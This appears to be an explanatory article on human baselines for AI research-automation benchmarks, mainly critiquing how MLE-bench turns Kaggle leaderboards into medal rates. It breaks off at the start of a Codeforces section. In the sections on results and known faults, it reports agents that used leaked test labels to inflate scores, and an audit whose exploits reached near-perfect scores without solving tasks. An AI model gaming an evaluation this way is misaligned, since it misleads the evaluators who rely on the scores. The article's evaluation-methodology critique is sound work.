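# Competition leaderboards and contest ratings as human baselines for AI research ability

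## Why human contest results are used to judge AI research ability

AI research automation means having AI systems do the work of AI researchers, such as building and training models, running experiments, and finding out why experiments failed. To measure how much of that work a system can do, evaluators test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many evaluators then compare the system's score with a human baseline, which is people's results on the same tasks.

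Three human baselines are common in this field: the leaderboards of Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website; the ratings of contestants on Codeforces, a programming contest website; and the scores of a small group of people with doctoral training in machine learning, whom OpenAI recruited to replicate research papers for its benchmark PaperBench. Kaggle and Codeforces contestants competed for prizes, rank or practice, and evaluators later used their results as baselines.

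### Why a raw score needs a human reference

Many machine-learning contests ask for a program that separates positive cases from negative ones, such as diseased tissue from healthy tissue. A common metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for ranking every positive case above every negative one. A score of 0.92 might win a contest with noisy data and come near the bottom of an easy one. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) faced this problem across the 75 past Kaggle contests in their benchmark, *MLE-bench*. The contests also use a variety of metrics, and the researchers found the raw scores hard to combine. Their headline figure is therefore the share of attempts in which an AI system would have won a Kaggle medal.

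Percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) scored AI systems by the weighted share of a paper's requirements that their code met, and the best system in the main experiment reached 21.0%. That score is less poor than it looks, because even the original authors' code would probably fall short of 100%, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's model o1.

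Evaluators of research automation have a further reason to want people in the comparison. Both papers propose their benchmarks as measures for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which each company states the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. The companies have revised all three policies since, and the later versions define the relevant capabilities partly by reference to human researchers:

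- In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "High" level for AI self-improvement is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. (The two benchmark papers refer to an older category, "model autonomy", which OpenAI has split into three.)
- Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will treat one threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five.
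- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a level at which a model can do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI capabilities, for about the same total cost.

OpenAI's wording may not last, because the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework.

These thresholds are not defined by medals or ratings, and winning a medal in a Kaggle contest takes much less than replacing a research staff would. But a benchmark gives an early and fairly inexpensive measure of some of the skills involved. Companies can also use evidence from their own laboratories. Google DeepMind, for example, reserves the right to consider how much AI is speeding up its own research, in addition to evaluations. Outsiders mostly cannot see such evidence, so public comparisons with people are more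 important to them.

### Kaggle, Codeforces and paper replication

Kaggle started in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2017. In a typical contest, a company or research group supplies a dataset and a problem, and chooses one metric in advance. Contestants, alone or in teams, train models on labelled data and submit predictions for unlabelled test data, often up to five times a day. During the contest, a public leaderboard ranks teams on part of the test data. A private leaderboard, covering the rest, decides the final result, because teams can tune their entries to the scores they see. Chan and colleagues, who use the private leaderboard, found submissions that fitted the public one too closely. The top teams earn bronze, silver or gold medals, with cut-offs that depend on how many teams entered. Some of the problems matter outside the contest. Those in MLE-bench include predicting how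 fast the mRNA molecules in COVID-19 vaccines break down and detecting ink in ancient scrolls that nobody can unroll.

Codeforces tests a different skill, which combines mathematical insight with fast, accurate coding. Its contests, called rounds, usually last two or three hours, and all contestants receive the same set of algorithmic problems. For each problem they write a program, which an automatic judge runs on a set of tests to check that it gives correct output within limits on running time and memory. Rank depends mainly on which problems a contestant solves and how quickly. Contestants don't have to clean datasets, train models or wait overnight for experiments to finish. After each rated round, the site adjusts every participant's contest rating. The gap between two people's ratings predicts who will place higher. Ratings appeal to AI developers because they place a model on a single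 scale with a very large number of people.

Replicating a paper means reproducing its results independently. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. The AI system receives a paper, along with some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code for the experiments without looking at the authors' own code. The evaluators then run the submission on a fresh machine, so that the system cannot pass off numbers it typed in as results. Starace and colleagues wrote a detailed marking scheme for each paper with one of its authors. The 20 schemes contain 8,316 separate requirements, and a language model does the marking. They estimate that each replication would take a human expert at least several days. This task is the closest of the three to what AI researchers do at work, and the most laborious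 to set up and mark.

The AI contestant in MLE-bench and PaperBench is an agent, a model that works over many steps, writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and search. Scaffolds greatly affect scores. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on MLE-bench in three scaffolds. It earned a medal in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests, but in only 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, which are both general-purpose. AIDE searches through a tree of candidate solutions and keeps prompting the model to improve until 24 hours have passed or it has produced 500 candidates, while the agents in the other two scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

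Starace and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the agent's option of finishing early and prompted it to work piece by piece. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their order. Far stronger models have since replaced all of these, but anyone who compares "a model" with people is still comparing a model plus a scaffold, and a different scaffold might produce a different result.

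### Three ways to get a human reference

The cheapest way to compare AI agents with people is to use a historical baseline, meaning results that people produced earlier for another purpose. For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues saved copies of Kaggle leaderboards and rank each agent's submission on them as if the agent had competed at the time.

For a fresh baseline, evaluators recruit people to do the same task as the AI system under stated conditions. PaperBench's baseline came from eight people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. Their scores were collected for the benchmark, unlike those on a Kaggle leaderboard, which are a historical record.

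In a live entry, an AI system competes in a contest at the same time as the human contestants. MLE-bench and PaperBench do not use live entries, and the Codeforces ratings that developers publish for their models usually do not come from them either. Since September 2024, Codeforces has forbidden contestants to use AI models to produce solutions during a contest. Developers have typically run their models on past or simulated rounds instead. For a past round, they calculate where the model would have placed among the people who took part, which is a historical baseline.

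Historical contest results appeal to evaluators partly because someone else has already paid for them. The 75 contests in MLE-bench carried $1,948,016 in prizes, or about $26,000 each, and a large contest draws more than a thousand teams, whose members often work on it for weeks or months. No benchmark developer is likely to buy that much skilled effort again. PaperBench planned three attempts at each of four papers for its new human baseline. A leaderboard also preserves the whole spread of results, so an evaluator can check whether an agent beats the typical entrant or only the weakest ones. Because the results stay fixed, evaluators can compare a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 with the same people.

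But the result of a human comparison depends on which contests the evaluator chooses. Weco AI reported that its agent, AIDE, beat more than half of the human competitors on the Kaggle contests the company had chosen. On MLE-bench, a different set of Kaggle contests, Chan and colleagues found that the best models of that period would have beaten the median human score only about 10% of the time. They concluded that their own selection was harder.

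### Conditions for a fair comparison

A claim that an AI system has reached human level on a task rests on six conditions.

1. The people and the AI system do the same task. Starace and colleagues gave their participants instructions as close as possible to those for the agents. With a past contest the evaluator has less control. Kaggle contestants could see a public score for their submissions and adjust, whereas an agent in MLE-bench can check only whether its file is valid.

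2. Evaluators score both on the same test. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret even after a contest ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues cut a rebuilt test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They expect the scores to be comparable with the old leaderboard, "especially on average". In a single contest where many teams finished close together, even a small shift could move an agent past a lot of them.

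3. The AI system has not seen the answers. Kaggle winners often post their methods online, where developers gather training data. If a model met the task, its solutions or its answers during training, its score may be inflated, an effect known as contamination. The original contestants had no winners' posts to learn from.

4. Both sides have comparable resources. In the main MLE-bench experiment an agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor for a problem on which people may have spent months. On the other hand, the agent could use methods that nobody had yet invented when some of the older contests took place.

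5. Evaluators know who the people were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's. A Kaggle leaderboard supplies the number of teams and their scores. It does not separate a professional who worked every evening for three months from a student who uploaded one file and forgot about it.

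6. The task bears on research. Chan and colleagues are frank that Kaggle contests come with a clear problem statement, clean data and a clear metric, while in real AI research there may be no clear problem statement at all, and working out the data and the metric is part of the job. Codeforces problems are further from research still. PaperBench is closer, although the idea and the design of the experiments come ready-made from the paper.

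Breaches of these conditions can bias the comparison in either direction. Contamination and newer methods raise the AI system's score, a short time limit probably lowers it, and a rebuilt test set could do either. If every error favoured the AI system, an evaluator could treat the result as an upper bound on its ability relative to people. Because the errors can favour either side, someone has to estimate the size of each one. The contest's relevance to research is a separate issue, because an agent could beat a well-described group of people in a fair contest and still be unable to choose a research question.

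## How MLE-bench turns Kaggle leaderboards into medals

### From 5,673 contests to 75

Kaggle's records listed 5,673 finished contests when Chan and colleagues began choosing tasks for MLE-bench in 2024. They dropped the community contests, which go through less quality control, leaving 586. Machine-learning engineers then screened those by hand. Each contest had to require skills that such engineers use today, have a description containing everything a contestant needed, and use a metric the team could compute on their own machines. The team avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle. They also required the training and test data to come from the same distribution, because they would have to rebuild most of the test sets. They kept 75 contests, plus seven more on which developers can try out their agents.

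The rule about distributions probably removed some contests in which the test data differed from the training data, such as scans from a different hospital or sales from a later year. In practice, models are often used on such data, and handling the difference can be a large part of an engineer's work.

Each contest has a complexity label based on how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Low complexity means under two hours (22 contests), medium means two to ten hours (38), and high means more than ten (15). A sensible solution can still fall far short of a medal. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the original experiments, won a medal in 34.3% of its attempts at low-complexity contests, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. The last two figures are within each other's margin of error, so whether a contest is labelled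 medium or high is little guide to how hard a medal is to win.

### How a submission earns a medal

An agent writes its predictions to a file, and a grading program that the team rewrote for each contest scores them on the contest's metric. The program then finds where that score would place on a copy of the private leaderboard saved between May and August 2024. The agent gets one graded submission per attempt.

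Kaggle's medal rules depend on the number of teams:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 1 for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 1 for every 500 teams |

In a contest with 1,500 teams, gold goes to the top 13, silver extends to 75th place and bronze to 150th, so an agent must match or beat the 150th team's score to earn a medal. With 150 teams, gold goes to the top 10, silver extends to 30th place and bronze to 60th. Some of MLE-bench's 75 contests never awarded medals on Kaggle, but Chan and colleagues apply the same rules to them.

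The benchmark's headline figure is the any-medal rate, which counts an attempt as a failure if it produces no valid file. About 17% of o1-preview's attempts produced none. Chan and colleagues wanted a demanding measure, and they point out that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. But those nine could choose their contests, and the ones in which they did badly don't count against them.

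### Whether a medal means the same thing everywhere

Under the thresholds in the table, the share of teams that can win a given medal depends on the size of the field. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% of a field of 1,500 but only the top 40% of a field of 150. Gold varies even more, from the top 10% of a very small field to the top 0.4% of the 4,539 teams in a contest on detecting toxic comments. This seems inconsistent with Chan and colleagues' statement that the thresholds vary with the number of teams so that a given medal reflects a similar achievement in every contest.

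The claim could still hold if small contests attracted much stronger fields. A contest with 1,500 teams may include many first-time Kaggle users, while one with 150 may consist mostly of specialists. But if the fields were equally strong, the 60th team out of 150 would finish around 600th out of 1,500, well outside the medals. Chan and colleagues don't measure how strong each field was, so I would treat the claim as an assumption.

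The rules also determine how an ordinary human entrant would do on the benchmark. Between 10% and 40% of the teams in any contest win a medal, so a team drawn at random from each leaderboard would have an any-medal rate in that range. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of teams for 17 of the 22 low-complexity contests, and on those a random team would win a medal about a fifth of the time. An any-medal rate of 15% or 20%, such as o1-preview's overall rate of 16.9%, is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the word "medal" suggests.

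### Results since 2024

That 16.9%, achieved with the AIDE scaffold, was the best result when the benchmark came out in October 2024. By May 2025, the same model had reached 22.4% with a different scaffold, and OpenAI's newer o3 had reached 31.6% with a third. The best rate was 48.4% in November 2025. An agent built mainly on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 61.3% in January 2026, and another matched it in February. Two more entries that month scored 62.7% and 77.8%, but their developers acknowledged that the agents had used leaked test labels.

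*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest later result on all 75 contests. Its system, PRAXIST, runs groups of agents in successive rounds and passes on what the agents learn in each round. PRAXIST won medals in 60 contests (80.0%). The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.8, which won medals in 55 (73.3%).

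Both figures come from a single pass through the benchmark. For each contest, Li and colleagues report PRAXIST's best officially graded attempt that passed their own integrity check, which is more generous than reporting the share of individual attempts that win a medal. They sensibly decline to compare their figures with the public MLE-bench results, which average several runs. The rise from 61.3% to 80.0% is therefore not a clean measure of progress.

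Some developers report only the 22 low-complexity contests, a cheaper subset called MLE-bench Lite. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a medal rate of 72.7% (16 of 22) for an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and saw its score after each of up to 100 attempts. On the same 22 contests, Claude Code's rate was 81.8% and PRAXIST's was 90.9%. The agent therefore trailed Claude Code, although its rate is close to the 73.3% that Claude Code achieved on the full benchmark.

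The saved leaderboards never change, so none of the rise since 2024 comes from weaker human competitors. Better models and scaffolds surely explain much of it. Developers have also had two years to adjust their scaffolds to the same 75 contests, which may have helped.

### Gold medals and Grandmasters

Kaggle gives the title of Grandmaster to people who have won five gold medals, among other achievements. o1-preview averaged seven golds across the 75 contests. Chan and colleagues note the comparison but caution that some of the contests gave no medals on Kaggle, that the benchmark uses slightly different data and grading, and that the agent often had newer technology than the original contestants.

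Agents can use newer methods than their human opponents had, which is a serious caveat. In the original experiments, agents won medals in contests that ended between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones. Recent contests are often harder, as Chan and colleagues note, but agents also have less of an advantage over opponents who had most of the same methods. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MLZero*, call the human baselines outdated for this reason. They add that MLE-bench's preparation scripts make the work easier by giving agents orderly data instead of raw files.

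The agents' medals are also more often gold than those of human contestants. In a contest with 1,500 teams, 13 of the 150 medals are gold, or about 9%, and in the smallest contests the share is about a quarter. More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold, and so were 49 of PRAXIST's 60. o1-preview failed to beat the median team in about 70% of its attempts, so its high share of golds did not come from being far stronger than the whole field.

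*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 22 low-complexity contests. The model beat the median in seven contests and won a medal in all seven, six of them gold. These agents seem to finish ahead of most competitors in some contests and in the lower half in the others. Newer methods, an easier test set or a remembered solution could each produce that result, and a medal count isn't enough to tell which did.

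### Where the thresholds mislead

In one low-complexity contest, teams write a program that recognises cacti in aerial photographs. Of the 1,221 teams, 150 have a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Bronze is meant to go to the top 122, so all three medal thresholds are exactly 1.0. The difference between 0.99996 and 1.0 has no practical importance, but, as Ko and colleagues point out, a submission with the lower score wins nothing while a perfect one wins gold.

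Three more of the low-complexity contests, including the one on toxic comments, have no tie at the top, but their top scores are very close to the median. Small changes in the data or the training run could move an agent past hundreds of teams in these contests.

Small fields cause a different distortion. Ko and colleagues examined 306 submissions from six versions of an agent, each of which made three eight-hour attempts at each of 17 low-complexity contests. The submissions won 31 golds, 17 of them in a single contest on detecting insults in online comments. That contest had only 50 teams, so fifth place was enough for gold. The submissions won no gold in 12 of the 17 contests and no medal in nine. On those nine, an agent could improve a great deal without changing its medal rate.

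Which contests are out of reach depends on the agent, though. Ko and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the code. PRAXIST won gold in 19 of the 22 low-complexity contests, so it must have won gold in at least nine of the twelve where the smaller model never did. An agent that strong has already reached the top grade in most of these contests, so medals can't show any further improvement there.

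Thresholds can even reverse the order of two agents. Ko and colleagues compared the plain AIDE agent with a version they call Fusion, in which a second model predicts how several candidate programs will run and the agent combines them into a new program. Each made 51 attempts:

| Measure | Plain AIDE | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medals | 6 | 3 |
| Medals of any kind | 11 | 11 |
| Valid submissions | 40 | 49 |
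| Mean percentile | 36.9 | 47.2 |

AIDE's gold-medal rate is twice Fusion's, their any-medal rates are equal, and Fusion's percentile is clearly higher. The gold counts are so small that one lucky run changes the rate by two percentage points. Fusion's higher percentile comes largely from ordinary submissions that beat a fair number of people without coming near a medal.

### Other ways to compare an agent with the leaderboard

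The simplest alternative is the above-median rate, the share of attempts that beat the median team. Its meaning doesn't depend on the number of teams, and a random human team would score about 50%. o1-preview scored 29.4%, which is less impressive than its seven golds. But this measure is also all-or-nothing, so it treats an agent that comes first the same as one that finishes just above the median.

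A percentile, the share of leaderboard entries that a submission beats, reflects differences across the whole leaderboard. Ko and colleagues make it their main measure and give invalid submissions a zero. Using percentiles instead of medals can considerably change how well an agent appears to perform. In their experiment, plain AIDE won a medal of any kind 21.6% of the time, slightly more often than a random team would on those contests, but its mean percentile was 36.9, well below the random team's 50 or so.

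Percentiles also work poorly on crowded leaderboards. In a contest on converting written English into its spoken form, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. Ko and colleagues cite this as a small gain that moves the percentile sharply. The gain is perhaps larger than it looks, since the error rate falls from 3.6% to 1.0%, but the 41-point jump still reflects how tightly the teams were packed more than the size of the improvement. In the cactus contest, percentiles penalize a tiny shortfall less than medals do, since the perfect submission and the one at 0.99996 both rank at the 87.7th percentile.

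Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, built a larger collection of more than 200 Kaggle contests, 68 of them from MLE-bench, in which agents can practise as well as take tests. Its measure, HumanRank, is close to a percentile. For an agent that places at rank p among N submissions, Zhou and colleagues give the formula as

HumanRank = 1 − p / N

with the result averaged over the public and private leaderboards. The last bronze medallist in a field of 1,500 gets 1 − 150/1,500 = 0.90, and the last one in a field of 150 gets 1 − 60/150 = 0.60. HumanRank thus keeps apart two results that the any-medal rate counts as equal, although it doesn't correct for the strength of the field either. Including the public leaderboard is a questionable choice, because an agent that had no chance to tune its entry to that leaderboard, as contestants did, may rank too low on it.

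Tam and colleagues leave ranks aside and measure how far an agent has come towards the gold threshold:

gold-normalised score = 100 × (s − s₀) / (g − s₀)

Here s is the agent's best score in a run, s₀ is the score of a do-nothing submission, and g is the gold threshold. The result is 0 for doing nothing and 100 for reaching gold, and the formula also works for metrics on which lower is better. It suits Tam and colleagues, who are comparing versions of one agent, because it registers small improvements even in contests where the agent never wins a medal.

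The score is much less informative as a comparison with people. If a do-nothing entry in the cactus contest scores 0.5, as guessing does, then an AUROC of 0.95 earns 90 points, even though at least 150 teams had perfect scores. The best version of Tam and colleagues' agent averaged 94.7 over ten contests, but readers can't tell from that average alone whether it would have beaten most human teams or only a few.

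## Whether scores on rebuilt test sets fit the original leaderboards

### Why most contests needed a new test set

MLE-bench usually awards medals by comparing scores from two different tests. The human teams were scored on Kaggle's original test data. In 71 of the 75 contests, the agent is scored on a rebuilt test set, which Chan and colleagues made from part of the public training data because Kaggle had not released the original labels (the correct answers).

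Their usual share was 10% of the training data, but they departed from it where a tenth would have been far too much or too little. These six contests give an idea of the range:

| Contest | Original training data | Original test data | MLE-bench test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults in online comments | 3,947 comments | 2,235 comments | original labels |
| New York taxi fares | 55.4 million rides | 9,914 rides | 9,914 rides |
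| Eye disease in retinal photographs (APTOS) | 3,662 images | 1,928 images | about 366 images |
| Birds in sound recordings | 322 recordings | 323 recordings | 64 recordings |
| Whale calls | four days of recordings | three days | two days |
| Kidney tissue under the microscope | 8 images | about 10 images | 3 images |

In the taxi contest, a tenth of the training data would have been about 5.5 million rides, hundreds of times the size of Kaggle's test. Chan and colleagues set aside only 9,914 rides, the same number as in Kaggle's test, so the agent loses almost no training data. In the kidney contest, by contrast, Kaggle had published only eight labelled images. Three of them went into the new test, which left the agent five to learn from.

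Four contests needed no new test set, because the original labels had since become public. Three are about insulting or toxic comments and one is about tagging sounds. Agents run by Ko and colleagues won more than half of their gold medals in the insults contest, and those golds probably don't come from an easy rebuilt test. But the test may still differ from the original, because Tam and colleagues count 2,647 test comments in MLE-bench's version, while Chan and colleagues list 2,235 for the original.

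To check the match elsewhere, Chan and colleagues made sure that each contest's example submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. They also confirmed that "sample and gold submissions" gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. These checks would catch a broken grading program or a badly unbalanced split, but they are much weaker evidence that the new test is as hard as the old one for a good model. An example file often has the same value in every row, and such a file scores 0.5 under AUROC on any test set, easy or hard. Chan and colleagues don't explain what a gold submission is. If it is a file of correct answers, it also gets the same score on any test set, a perfect one. Medal thresholds lie between those extremes, and the team would have had to rerun strong human solutions on the new split to check scores in that range.

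### Sampling noise

A small test set can happen to contain more easy cases than usual. For an accuracy p measured on n cases, the typical size of this chance variation is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The rebuilt APTOS test has about 366 images. If its metric were an accuracy near 0.92, the standard error would be √(0.92 × 0.08 / 366) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. The contest's bronze and gold thresholds are only 1.6 points apart. An agent whose true accuracy lay exactly midway between them would miss bronze altogether on more than a quarter of such test sets, and reach gold just as often. With all 1,928 of Kaggle's test images the standard error would be 0.6 points, and the same agent would miss bronze about one time in ten. (The real metric penalises large errors more heavily than small ones, so these figures are only an illustration.)

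Human contestants also faced sampling noise, but they all faced the same sample. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on contest leaderboards, re-examined a Kaggle contest on photo quality by splitting its 12,000 test cases into public and private parts in different ways. The scores of the top 50 submissions moved together, with most doing better on the private part under some splits and worse under others. A shift like that leaves the order of the human teams largely intact. In MLE-bench, the human scores stay fixed and only the agent's score shifts, so an easy sample can lift the agent past teams that would have gained just as much from it.

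Repeating the run doesn't remove the problem, because every run faces the same rebuilt test. Published margins of error usually leave this uncertainty out. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) report a medal rate of 55.7% for a simple coding agent on 14 of the contests, with a 95% interval from 48.2% to 62.9%. The interval covers variation between runs but holds the contests fixed. They also point out that the differences between published MLE-bench agents can be smaller than the spread between runs, which doesn't include the uncertainty from the test sets.

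Over 75 contests, lucky and unlucky samples should partly cancel, which is presumably why Chan and colleagues expect the scores to be comparable on average. But the effects may not cancel completely in a medal count. If an agent tends to finish just below bronze, a lucky sample can give it a medal, while an unlucky one takes nothing away. The reverse is true for an agent that tends to finish just above bronze, so noise would tend to raise a weak agent's medal count and lower a strong agent's.

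### Training data, speakers and grading programs

Examples moved into a rebuilt test set can't be used for training, which puts the agent at a disadvantage because the human contestants could train on all of them. The loss is probably minor when a contest has 100,000 examples and a tenth of them are moved. It could matter a good deal in the kidney contest, or in the one on whale calls, where Chan and colleagues split four days of recordings evenly, so the agent has two days to train on and the contestants had four. In a contest on recognising hand gestures, the agent gets three of the four original batches of training data. Chan and colleagues don't measure how much these losses affect the agent's scores.

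A rebuilt test can also set an easier kind of task. A model that recognises short spoken commands has more trouble with voices that don't occur in its training data, and a test that contains only new speakers measures how well it handles them. In MLE-bench's speech contest, the program that prepares the data fails to keep the training and test speakers separate. An agent can therefore train its model on recordings of people who also appear in the test, and may score higher as a result. The same program also leaves a much wider range of labels in the test than it should, which could well make the task harder, so the overall effect on the agent's score is unclear.

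The split in the speech contest looks like a mistake rather than a policy, because Chan and colleagues preserved such separations in other contests. In a lung disease contest, they moved whole patients into the test set, so no patient appears in both the training and test data. In a clothing recommendation contest, Kaggle tested contestants on purchases from the seven days after the training period, and the rebuilt test covers the last seven days of the original training data.

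*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, describes a contest for the trading firm Optiver in which private scores varied more than public ones and improved only very gradually. Contestants could adapt their entries to the public test data but not to the private data. A test set made from a random tenth of the training data would not reproduce a gap like that. Chan and colleagues required training and test data to come from the same distribution, which should have kept the most extreme cases out of the benchmark.

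The grading programs could also cause a mismatch. Chan and colleagues wrote their own from the description of each metric on the contest's website, and if they misread a description, the agent's score would be on a slightly different scale from the human scores. They also made every contest accept a simple file of predictions, even where Kaggle had asked contestants to submit code. But their comparison of example submissions is a good way to catch grading errors, so I worry less about this than about the size of the test sets.

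### The same agents on Kaggle's own tests

Kaggle still scores late submissions to some closed contests on the original test data, so results on rebuilt tests can be checked directly. In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) selected 15 low-complexity MLE-bench contests that still accepted late submissions and had no more than a gigabyte of data. They compared medals on the rebuilt tests with medals on Kaggle's own tests for six combinations of agent and model, running each combination once.

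They report percentages, all of which are multiples of one fifteenth after rounding, so a single medal is worth nearly seven points. Converted back into numbers of contests, the results are:

| Agent and model | Medals on rebuilt tests | Medals on Kaggle's tests | Contests with a medal on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
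| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every system had a lower medal rate on Kaggle's tests (7% to 13%) than on the rebuilt ones (13% to 27%). Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates.

That conclusion rests on very few medals. AIDE with o1-preview won three medals only on the rebuilt tests and one only on Kaggle's, and no row in the table is more lopsided. If each of those four medals had been equally likely to come from either test, three or more would have come from the rebuilt tests 31% of the time, so no single row is convincing. All six rows lean the same way, which is stronger evidence, but the systems attempted the same 15 contests and several share a model or a scaffold, so these aren't six independent results.

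The lack of overlap is harder to explain than the lower rate. The six systems won nine medals on Kaggle's tests, but the same system also won a medal on the rebuilt test in only three of those cases. If the rebuilt tests were simply easier, nearly all nine should have been medals there too. There must also be a lot of random variation, some of which may come from the agents. An agent has to produce separate predictions for each test, and Kulibaba and colleagues don't make clear whether the same trained models produced both. Agents often win medals in different contests from one run to the next, so two runs on the same test would have disagreed fairly often too. In the original MLE-bench experiments, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight.

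In several of the 15 contests, very small score differences also decide medals. For one contest on tabular data, Kulibaba and colleagues list the bronze threshold as 0.99818 and the gold threshold as 0.99823. Tam and colleagues count 100,000 rows in its rebuilt test, far more than in most contests, but still too few to separate bronze from gold reliably. If the score were an accuracy, its standard error would be about 0.00014, nearly three times the gap between the two thresholds.

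Kulibaba and colleagues also introduce their own benchmark and agent, KompeteAI, and they leave the agent out of this comparison. Their result suggests that medal rates on MLE-bench's easier contests may be too high, at least for the agents of 2024 and 2025, and that a medal in a single contest is weak evidence that the agent would have won one on Kaggle.

The medal rates in the table roughly halve, but that doesn't provide a correction factor for PRAXIST's 80.0%. Most of PRAXIST's medals are gold, so it can often drop some distance before it loses a medal altogether.

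In a separate experiment on the same 15 contests, Kulibaba and colleagues measured the share of human entrants that each agent beat on Kaggle's own leaderboard, averaged over three runs. The results ranged from 32.5% for AIDE to 47.6% for KompeteAI, so all five agents did worse on average than the median entrant would have. These figures don't depend on a rebuilt test set, and small differences around a medal threshold affect them less.

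A better test of the rebuilt sets would score the same program on both versions of each contest, repeat this several times and cover contests of all three complexity levels. No such replication seems to exist. *Agent K*, a study of another agent for data-science contests, also questions whether a high rank on MLE-bench would hold on the original leaderboard, and evaluates its agent on Kaggle's private tests. Using the private tests avoids the problem but can't show how much it affects everyone who uses the rebuilt sets, and is possible only where Kaggle still accepts late submissions.

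### Leaked labels and other known faults

The benchmark's maintainers at OpenAI list known problems with 11 of the 75 contests. Three are on the list only because their leaderboards are so crowded. Four have faults in how the data was prepared, including the speech contest and a chemistry contest in which agents predict the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms. In the chemistry contest, one file of molecular structures lacks the molecules in the test, but this may not hurt agents much because, according to the contest's description, separate files hold the same structures. Of the other two contests with data faults, one has a mismatched checksum, a code for verifying that a download is intact, and the other has an example submission with missing columns.

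The other four contests have label leaks, meaning that the files given to the agent reveal the test answers. In three of them, an agent can use the leak to get a perfect or nearly perfect score without building a useful model.

In one of the four contests, participants predict whether a request for free pizza will succeed. The maintainers say this contest should be dropped. Its human scores also look odd, since Kulibaba and colleagues list a silver threshold of 0.76 and a gold threshold of 0.98, a very large gap by Kaggle's standards. Some of the original contestants may have found the leak too, which would make the human baseline unreliable as well.

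Four contests out of 75 can add at most 5.3 percentage points to an any-medal rate, and less if the agent would have won some of those medals anyway. The maintainers mark entries submitted after April 24, 2025, if their developers say the agent used leaked labels. Two marked entries, at 77.8% and 62.7%, led the public results in April 2026, ahead of the two unmarked entries at 61.3%.

If the full 5.3 points were subtracted from both marked entries, the second would drop to about 57%, behind the best unmarked entries, but the first would still lead by about 11 points. Its lead is largest in the high-complexity contests, where it won medals 71.1% of the time and the two best unmarked entries won them at most 42.2% of the time. Only one of those 15 contests has a listed leak, so such leaks can't explain most of the lead.

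An unmarked entry may not be clean either, since the mark depends on what developers disclose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks for AI agents in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* On nine of them, including MLE-bench, they built exploits that earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. The ceiling of 5.3 points applies only to the leaks on the maintainers' list, though the audit isn't evidence against any particular entry.

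The maintainers have put off repairs to avoid invalidating results developers have already submitted. For now, they ask developers to keep counting the faulty contests in their overall scores. They plan to repair the listed problems together in a second version, label each result with the version it used, and then archive and replace the current results.

The second version had not appeared by April 2026, and it doesn't seem to have come into use since. In an August paper, Li and colleagues still evaluated PRAXIST on the full set of 75 contests. Tam and colleagues' November paper still includes the pizza contest as one of the ten in its average. The published plan also doesn't include obtaining Kaggle's original labels. Without them, the second version would still have small test sets and withhold some training data from the agent.

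## How a model is given a Codeforces rating

A Kaggle medal depends on one leaderboard, while a Codeforces rating combines results from many rounds. Evaluators usually have to estimate the rating a model would have earned, and their estimates for the same model can differ by hundreds of points.

### What a rating predicts

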